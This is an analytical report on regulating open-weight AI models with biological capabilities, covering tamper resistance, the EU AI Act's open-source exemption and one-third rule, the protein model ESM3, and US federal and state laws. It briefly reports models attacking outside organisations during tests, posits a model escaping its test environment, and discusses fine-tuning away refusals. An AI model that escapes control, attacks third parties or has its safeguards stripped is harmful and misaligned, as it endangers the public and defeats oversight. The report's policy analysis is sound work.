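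Work on biological models has reached a similar point. In 2026, a group that includes Chan and two of her co-authors introduced weight locking for models of DNA. This method changes the weights so that standard fine-tuning recovers less of the restricted ability, without initially changing how the model behaves. Attackers who understood the method still recovered some of that ability, and the group recommends using it only alongside other safeguards. RAND's Guerra says it is "unclear whether we'll ever be able to get there" on tamper resistance, and adds that closed models are not tamper-free either.

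### What a law could test before publication

A regulator could test default refusals today with a set of questions like BioTIER's, including harmless ones to check whether the model refuses too much. Published weights do not change, so the result would stay accurate for those weights, whereas a hosted model's score can change by more than ten points within weeks. But a good score would apply only to the unaltered model.

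A law that requires data exclusion has to apply before training starts, because a developer that discovers a failed filter at the end may have to train the model again from scratch. The regulator could ask for records of what the developer removed, then test the finished model with and without relevant documents supplied. Companies currently publish so little about their filters that a duty to disclose more would be useful even without a required standard.

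The most informative test would measure what a model can do after a skilled team has spent a fixed amount of time and money trying to undo its safeguards. The result would be a minimum estimate of the danger, because another team might find a better method. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. They also found no agreed procedure for running one. A law could already require developers to run the test and report the results, but any pass mark would be partly arbitrary.

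SecureBio proposes that models answer sensitive research questions for verified scientists and refuse them for everyone else. This works only on hosted models, as do filters and monitoring. The main weakness of excluding hazardous data from training is that a model can still use the knowledge if someone supplies it later. This is an advantage on a hosted model, where O'Brien and colleagues suggest the provider could supply the knowledge to trusted users from a separate database. Anyone can supply it to a downloaded model, so if testing shows that a model remains dangerous after tampering, the only dependable safeguard is to keep its weights private.

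## When does the EU's open-source exemption stop applying?

An open-source model loses its exemption under the EU AI Act when it enters the Act's highest tier, for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its provider, usually the developer that puts it on the market, must then assess and reduce its risks, whatever the licence. Entry to the tier depends on training compute and general ability, so biological capability alone will rarely qualify a model. The Act does not flatly prohibit publishing weights, but the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is much more effective before the weights are public.

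### Separate rules for systems and models

The Act has one open-source exemption for AI systems and another for AI models. A model is the trained file, and a system is a product built around one, such as a chatbot. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from the Act unless they count as high-risk, involve a prohibited practice, or fall under the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

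The exemption for AI systems does not cover the models inside them. The rules on general-purpose models still apply when a developer builds a model into a product, so a company can't avoid them by publishing the weights as part of an open-source chatbot. The exemption for models, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), is much narrower and removes only three duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Most biological models generate none of these. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, even if the download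 is free, and the developer remains the provider even if someone else runs the site. The rules also apply to developers outside the EU. They cover only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which probably excludes some university releases.

### What the exemption removes

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, lists providers' basic duties and the open-source exemption from two of them. Article 54 contains the exemption from a third. The middle column below assumes the model meets every condition for the exemption.

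| Duty | Open-source model below the systemic-risk tier | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, including test results | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
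| Cooperation with authorities | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission of the model | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

Lawmakers reasoned that publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information already provides much of the transparency that the documents would give. But as the European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into the model or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright remain.

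Below the systemic-risk tier, an open-source developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but neither duty has much to do with biosecurity. The developer doesn't have to record how it tested its model or what it found, so it could publish a model with unusually strong biological capabilities without documenting any biological tests.

### Which licences qualify

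A provider loses the exemption if its licence withholds any of the rights to obtain, use, modify or redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or requires a separate agreement for certain commercial uses. Nor does it qualify if companies with many users need extra permission, as Meta's Llama licences have required for those with more than 700 million monthly users.

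A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, directly or indirectly. Under the Commission's guidelines, making the model free for academic use but charging for commercial use counts as monetisation. So does offering the model only on the developer's own site, if users have to pay or see advertisements there, and so does collecting users' personal data, unless the developer needs the data solely to keep the model secure. The developer can sell optional support or a premium version as long as the model itself remains free. These conditions exist because the exemption rewards developers for contributing to research and the wider economy, and a developer that reserves the commercial value for itself contributes less.

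The exemption is more lenient towards safety restrictions. A licence can prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups, so a ban on weapons development should be compatible with the exemption. Developers can also verify users before a download if they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. But the licence must let each approved user pass the model on, so verification can't keep the weights within a trusted group.

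The developer of a smaller model that fails these conditions can still publish the weights, but has to prepare the two sets of documents and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The Commission considers whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working rule is that the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

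The example model with 100 billion weights took about 9 × 10^24 operations to train. To become a provider, a modifier would have to use more than 3 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training the whole model on another 5 trillion word fragments. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million fragments in their longest attempt to restore excluded knowledge. Training this larger model on that much text would take 6 × 100 billion × 300 million, or 1.8 × 10^20 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the original training.

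Someone who removes a model's refusals therefore stays far below the one-third threshold, even if the change makes the model much more dangerous. Since the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes the systemic risk and treat the modifier as a provider anyway. But in its FAQ, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers only above one third.

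The rule leaves most of the responsibility with the original provider. The Commission justifies it partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including fine-tuning that takes little compute, when it assesses a systemic-risk model before publishing the weights.

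A modifier who uses more than a third of a systemic-risk model's original training compute takes on all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. For other models, the modifier's documentation covers only the changes. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model.

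The rule is less clear for models just below the systemic-risk tier. Someone who adds 3.5 × 10^24 operations to the example model becomes the provider of the modified model. The Commission's counting rules also include the original training, so the total is 1.25 × 10^25 and the modified model enters the tier. If the modifier added only 2 × 10^24, the total would still exceed 10^25, but the added compute would be less than one third of the original training compute, the threshold for becoming a provider. It is unclear who, if anyone, would then have to notify the Commission.

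### How an open model enters the systemic-risk tier

Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The example below shows the process for a developer that plans to train a model with 200 billion weights on 25 trillion word fragments and publish it under a free licence.

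1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates the compute at 6 × 200 billion × 25 trillion, or 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold.
2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold. The notice gives the compute figure and explains how the developer estimated it.
3. The developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception. It has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results.
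4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The systemic-risk duties apply in the meantime, so the developer gains no time by objecting.
5. If the Commission rejects the argument, the exemption does not apply. The developer can still publish the weights under the same licence, but it has every duty in the right-hand column of the table.

If the Commission accepts the argument, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the developer. An open-source model can then qualify for the ordinary exemption. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

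A model can also enter the systemic-risk tier later. The Commission counts the original training and any further development by the same provider as work on a single model, and adds up the compute. A developer that published a model below 10^25 and keeps training it may therefore cross the threshold with an update. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can also designate a model that hasn't reached the threshold. The provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models.

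Some capable models may stay below the threshold because of how the Commission counts compute. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The Commission counts the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the outputs are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model could therefore gain a good deal of the larger model's biological knowledge with a small fraction of its recorded compute. Estimates also need to be accurate only to within 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25.

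The "most advanced" standard is also hard to apply to open models because it changes as the frontier advances. If the best open models trail the frontier by four to six months, the provider of a large one might argue that it is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission will weigh benchmark scores and how far the model exceeds the threshold, and says it will accept the argument only if it manifestly calls the presumption into question. It is unclear how large a lag would be enough. A rule tied to the frontier could release an open model from its duties because closed models had improved, even though the open model had become no safer.

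### Where biological risk comes in

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that can have a significant effect on the EU market, including through harm to public health, safety or public security. One example in Recital 110 is lower barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But these passages describe risks from models that are already near the frontier, and no article places a model in the systemic-risk tier because it could help with a biological weapon.

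The effect is clearest in a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations that performs moderately on most tasks but exceptionally well on virology. Its developer does not have to notify the Commission or assess biological risk, and gets the full exemption if the model has a free licence. The Commission could try to designate the model under the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of weights, benchmark performance, the number of business users, and the type of data the model handles, such as biological sequences. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can issue an alert about a concrete risk. The Commission would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which would be difficult for a model with a single dangerous strength.

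Biological risk matters a great deal inside the tier because Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use. A serious assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what people could do after removing the safeguards. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, though protecting weights from theft does little once anyone can download them.

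Excluding data from training doesn't remove a model from the systemic-risk tier, because the Commission rejects the argument that a model poses no systemic risk once its developer has mitigated that risk. The provider can still count the exclusion towards its duty to reduce the risk.

### Does any provision amount to "do not release"?

No article of the AI Act requires the Commission's approval before a developer publishes weights, and a developer who notifies the Commission doesn't have to wait for a reply. The closest thing to a rule against release is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help providers comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but providers who don't sign have to show by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

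The Code's safety and security chapter, as published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk in advance and decide for themselves whether a model meets them. If it doesn't, the signatory must not proceed until it has reduced the risk, and may have to keep the model off the market.

Under the Code, signatories' safeguards must also withstand attempts to defeat them, including fine-tuning, to a degree that suits the planned method of release. For example, signatories can give vetted users access first and hold back the downloadable weights. Because refusals are easy to remove, a developer that found serious biological capability in its model would struggle to meet this standard with refusal training alone. Signatories must secure weights against theft only until they publish them,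 and the commitment doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission itself may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern, but the text attaches no such condition to restriction or recall. Before making a request, the Commission may start a formal dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, and it can then make those commitments binding.

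A provider that refuses a request under Article 93 risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies only to companies with turnover above €500 million.

It is less certain whether the Commission could use Article 93 to stop a model's first publication, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes a similar dispute about incidents during testing in 2026. Legal experts doubted that the Act covered them, while a Commission official argued that it could if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

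The Commission is in a much stronger position when a developer releases a model in stages. A model offered through an API is already on the market, so the Commission could ask the provider not to add downloadable weights. If the developer releases the weights immediately, the Commission would have to rely on the early notice and the developer's cooperation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline covers DeepSeek R1, which came out in January 2025, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI published on 5 August 2025. The Commission applies this deadline to an older model throughout its lifecycle, so later versions from the same provider probably have it too.

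The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions. It says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published on its advice site, that it may use its formal powers where these discussions are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler also reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

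Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined the Commission's informal discussions. These requests can affect open-source developers of any size, because the exemption does not remove the duty to publish a training summary. The second set covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. A developer of downloadable weights could say very little about monitoring private use.

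The Commission did not initially name the recipients of its information requests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked outside organisations during tests. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so some of the recipients probably do too. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, and Hardwareluxx reported in October that the Commission had so far only asked for information, without finding an infringement or imposing a penalty.

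Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, but that very capable models might later help people develop biological weapons. She thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her position goes further than the Act, which leaves the first judgement to the developer. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself and rely less on what companies report, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

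### Recalling files that people have copied

The Act defines recall of an AI system as a measure aimed at returning the system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Article 93 applies both terms to models without specifying how they apply to a file that has already been downloaded.

The provider of a downloadable model can delete its own copy, ask hosting platforms to remove theirs, close its API and warn companies that use the model. Companies that sell AI products in the EU have reason to cooperate, because regulators can find them. A recall could therefore sharply reduce a model's ordinary commercial use.

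It would do much less about people who want to misuse the model, since they can keep their copies. The provider could not do much through the licence either. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, grants permanent and irrevocable rights, and a licence that let the developer cancel everyone's right to use the model would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's definition of open source. Derivatives are also a problem, since Article 93 is directed at providers and most people who fine-tune a model never become providers.

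According to Recital 112, early notification is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. Developers can notify the Commission before training begins, which leaves time to ask for biological tests or propose a staged release.

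## Which rules cover models trained on biological data?

Few rules appear to cover the published weights of a biological model. The EU's duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on developers whose models produce language, which a model of proteins or DNA usually doesn't. The United States set a compute threshold for biological models in 2023, revoked it less than fifteen months later, and does not seem to have replaced it. Most biological models come from universities, and their developers have rarely added safeguards of their own.

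### ESM3 and the definition of a general-purpose model

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) checked the protein model ESM3 against the AI Act clause by clause in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. A user enters what is known about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion weights. The developer offers the 7-billion and 98-billion versions only through an API with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the small version because it is the easiest for a malicious user to copy and run.

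Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality, the range of tasks it can perform and its usefulness in other products. The Act's recitals and the Commission's guidelines add more specific indicators.

| Test | Small ESM3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build it into many other systems (Article 3(63)) | Its predictions feed into software for ranking and screening proteins | Met |
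| "Significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks (Article 3(63)) | Many tasks, all about proteins | Unclear |
| At least a billion weights, trained at scale by self-supervision (Recital 98) | 1.4 billion weights | Met |
| More than 10^23 operations (guidelines) | Sources conflict | Doubtful |
| Generates language, or images or video from text (guidelines) | Generates protein sequences and structures | Not met |

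The Act doesn't explain whether generality within one science is enough. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their shapes, find a sequence that folds into a given shape and label a protein's function, and a biologist might well call those distinct tasks. But Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as its examples.

Under the Commission's guidelines, ESM3 falls outside the rules. The Commission chose language as its test because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". Its examples of models outside the rules include those trained to play chess or to model the weather or physical systems. However, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and do not bind the courts.

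The compute test is harder to apply than Qureshi and colleagues suggest, because the figure they give for the smallest ESM3 probably belongs to the 98-billion-weight version. They report 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, about ten times the guideline figure of 10^23, and 771 billion tokens (units of training data). The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion, or about 6.5 × 10^21, which is some 165 times lower than the published figure and well below the guideline figure. The same calculation for the 98-billion-weight version gives 4.5 × 10^23, much closer to the published figure. If the published figure does belong to that version, the smallest model, which anyone can download, meets neither condition of the guidelines' test. Dropping the language requirement would then bring in only the 98-billion-weight version, which the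 developer keeps on its own servers.

### Designation and the research exclusion

Classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model would not by itself require its developer to assess biological risk. Because part of ESM3's licensing is non-commercial, the developer would probably lose the open-source exemption and have to write technical documentation. The duty to assess biological risk begins in the systemic-risk tier. ESM3 is below the 10^25 threshold on any estimate, so it would enter that tier only if the Commission designated it.

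The designation criteria in Annex XIII offer some support for designating ESM3, since they mention biological sequences and researchers regard ESM3 as a leading model for protein design. Qureshi and colleagues take the mention of sequences as a sign that lawmakers had biological risk in mind. But the Commission can designate only a model that already counts as general-purpose, and ESM3 would also have to match the most advanced models in capability or impact.

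To show that ESM3 has such an impact, Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that the model could make four of them easier. Small gains at several steps can add up. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each step, the chance of completing all seven would be 0.5^7, or 0.8%. Raising the chance at four steps to 75% would bring the total to 0.75^4 × 0.5^3, or about 4%. Yet if the attacker had almost no chance at one of the other steps, the total would stay close to zero. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and rest on ESM3's documentation rather than measurements, and that the seven-step framework simplifies obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection. This evidence seems too weak to support a designation that the developer could contest.

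They propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing text, which they consider the easiest short-term step. It could also rewrite the guidelines without anyone else's approval, and they would like it to do both. Lawmakers could amend Article 51 to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. This would be the most reliable fix, because it removes the generality test that ESM3 fails, but it would take years. The fourth remedy is to use laws other than the AI Act.

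A broader definition would still exclude many academic models. The Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. ESM3's developer lost that exclusion when it published the weights. But a university laboratory that publishes a model with a paper may still have no duties, because the Act covers only commercial supply. Since universities produce most biological models, this limit could matter more than the language test.

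### The US threshold of 10^23 operations

The only biology-specific compute threshold that a government is known to have adopted appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. As Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains, the order set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general and one a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Developers of models above either threshold had to report to the government on their cybersecurity, adversarial testing and other risk management, but they did not need permission to publish weights.

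Epoch AI examined nearly a hundred biological models and found only one above the US reporting threshold of 10^23 operations: xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. A US reporting duty would have been hard to enforce against a Chinese developer, so at first the threshold served mainly as a warning to developers of the next generation of American models. For ESM3, released in 2024, the threshold would have covered the 98-billion-parameter version but almost certainly not the downloadable one.

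The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained with 10^25 operations reads about ten trillion tokens. The roughly seven billion protein sequences then in public databases would come to about two trillion tokens if they averaged 300 letters each. A developer could therefore train such a model on all of those sequences without having to report it. The model would be below the general threshold of 10^26 operations, and the 10^23 threshold would not apply because only about a fifth of the training data would be biological. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text along with protein and gene databases. It was trained with more than 10^23 operations but was probably not covered by the biological clause.

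The White House order also included biology provisions that did not depend on compute. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend how to oversee the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It commissioned a National Academies study that was to cover models trained on biological data. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant holders to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

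President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). No federal compute threshold for biological models appears to have followed. Peppin et al. (2025), who surveyed biological rules for AI later that year, described the lower threshold as part of a rescinded order.

A replacement might need a different measure. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes overseeing only biological models trained with very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, or with less compute on especially sensitive data. The largest biological training runs Epoch AI has recorded used around 10^24 operations, so for now only the second criterion could have any effect. A criterion based on sensitive data would also fit the technology better, because according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, progress in the field depends more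 on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and this may be even truer of the capabilities that matter for misuse.

### Export controls, the Biotech Act and DNA orders

The EU's dual-use regulation could in principle also cover a model's weights. It controls exports of goods and software with both civilian and military uses, including some biotechnology. Qureshi and colleagues report that its list does not currently include biological model weights or software. Adding them might slow their spread across borders, but Qureshi and colleagues note that it would not address the risk from malicious users inside the EU.

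The European Commission also proposed a Biotech Act in 2025, mainly to strengthen Europe's biotechnology and biomanufacturing industries. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that this or a related measure could be extended to require risk assessments for biological models, but they describe the initiatives as early-stage. The proposal therefore gives developers no reason yet to withhold weights.

In the UK, the idea was also still only a proposal in the sources from 2024 and 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, lists an option in which regulators would identify the riskiest biological tools, require risk assessments and allow unrestricted access only for researchers with relevant expertise. Smith, Rose and colleagues argued for government action in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR),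 a British think tank.

Controls on DNA orders apply later, when a digital sequence is made into a physical molecule. They are useful for open-weight models because a supplier can check an order without knowing which model produced the sequence or whether anyone had tampered with that model. But Chan and colleagues explain that screening has relied largely on similarity to known hazardous sequences, and that AI can produce working sequences that look quite different. Suppliers will have to improve their screening as the models improve, whatever lawmakers decide about open weights.

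### Surveys of openness and safeguards

Researchers have tried to count these models in two surveys. The first is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and CLTR published in 2025 and from which Chan and colleagues took their figures on leading tools. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team sorted tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, then chose 57 at the frontier and scored each on factors including capabilities, maturity and availability. Zakaria gives a total of 1,131 tools, slightly more than the 1,107 that Chan and colleagues cite.

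RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, for high concern, and 15 Amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The widely quoted finding that 61.5% of the most worrying tools are fully open source therefore refers to eight of those 13. Availability was also part of the assessment, so open tools were probably more likely to be rated Red. The figure shows that some capable tools are freely available, but it is weak evidence that dangerous tools are more open than others.

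Epoch AI's newer survey covers models released since September 2024. Its researchers collected about 34,000 papers, used language models to filter them and extract details, and ended with 1,196 models. They checked 72 notable ones by hand, along with every model with a reported safeguard. Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard. The share was 95% among the frontier language models in the survey and 1.4%, or about 17 models, among the remaining biological models. The developers of around six of those 17 filtered the training data, as the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 did.

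An earlier count by Villalobos and Atanasov, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, covered more than 360 models and found safeguards on fewer than 3%. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards. Both counts rely on what developers wrote down, so they may miss some precautions. Epoch AI also has little information about models that drug companies keep in-house, and it did not test whether the safeguards work.

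Epoch AI found open weights for only about 23% of models, while the Global Risk Index found at least one open component in 82.5% of leading tools. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an open component may be code or data. Epoch AI also found that 58% of developers publish the code to run their model, 46% share the training data and 28% share the training code. When a model is small and its data and training code are public, a skilled user could train a similar one without the weights. A rule that covered only weights would therefore be less effective here than for a large language model, which few groups could afford to retrain.

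### The case for leaving these models alone

Most biological models are small. The typical model listed by Epoch AI has between tens of millions and a few billion weights, and some were trained in about a day on a single graphics processor. A rule with a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to a very large number of laboratories. Many of these have no compliance staff, and about 29% of the models with known developers involved organisations in more than one country. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warns in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them too, the risk persists and research may move elsewhere. NTIA adds that targeted restrictions on certain classes of model may have fewer drawbacks than broad ones.

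The scientific value of openness is also easier to demonstrate for biological models than for chatbots. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 models, about one in five, started from somebody else's model. Researchers built 58 of them on ESM-2, a family of protein models whose weights anyone can download. If ESM-2 had been kept private, many of those groups would have needed permission to use it or money to train their own models.

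Nobody knows how much these models would help an attacker. Peppin and colleagues argue that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then confirmed in experiments. Models in the Evo family have produced 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, but a virus able to cause a human epidemic would need many further properties. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in a comment to NTIA that it knew of no published test of how much biological design tools would add to weapons work. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticizes the lack of basic measurements, though it identifies several good tests of language models.

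This uncertainty is a reason to avoid broad restrictions, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that they may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy. The skill needed to use them has been a natural barrier, and AI agents are lowering it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry group's brief, warns that agents and biological tools may pose greater risks together than either does alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies have responded by limiting public access to agents that can run biological tools, although researchers complain that the safeguards often block harmless work. Those limits apply only to hosted agents, so someone who downloads an open-weight language model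 and a biological model can connect them without any such check.

The case for regulation is therefore strongest for a small number of tools. A duty to assess risk before publication could apply only to models like the 13 rated Red. The regulator would have to update its list of covered models often, since most of the 57 leading tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers assessed them.

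## Do US state laws apply to published weights?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to published weights if the model's training compute exceeds a set threshold. All three treat publishing weights as deploying a model, and none exempts open-source developers. They require developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit. None forbids a release because of biological risk. New York's legislature passed a ban on releases that would create unreasonable risk, but lawmakers removed it in 2026. The laws have probably had little effect on open-weight developers so far, because the best-documented open models fall well below the compute threshold.

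### From SB 1047 to three similar laws

California's legislature made its first attempt in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have made developers liable for harm.

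Critics called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, since a developer cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. The developer could also have faced liability claims over uses that it could neither see nor stop.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and called for rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities develop. In a passage quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office, a working group created after the veto reported in 2025 that there was more evidence than at the time of its March draft that AI models add to biological and other weapons risks involving novices. Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, introduced SB 53, which became law without the earlier bill's shutdown duty, pre-training requirements or liability rules. He also meant SB 53 to spare startups and researchers who fine-tune or use open models, according to *California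 lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. A July 2025 draft required independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text did not.

Two months before California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework aimed at open-weight models. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice,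 because developers will offer their models in these states as well as elsewhere.

The table compares AGORA's archive copy of California's statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalty figures come from an earlier, engrossed version of the bill.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
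|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Covered model | General-purpose, more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
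| Open-source exemption | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Statement to the state before deployment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws define a frontier model as one above the compute threshold, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A frontier developer whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds the revenue threshold is a large frontier developer.

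Under the state laws, a risk is catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material and the developer's own conduct would materially contribute to the harm. The model must also give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. None of the laws defines "expert-level". OpenAI's High category covers meaningful help to novices, and it is unclear whether a model that only raised a novice to the level of a competent technician would meet the states' test.

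### Publishing weights counts as deployment

All three laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights on a public site allows all four. A hosted service usually allows only use and combination with other software, so "modification" and "copying" best describe downloadable weights.

Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and Illinois also exempts research. A developer could therefore give weights to vetted testers without deploying the model. An argument that a public download is also a research release looks weak, because anyone can take the files and research would have to be the main purpose.

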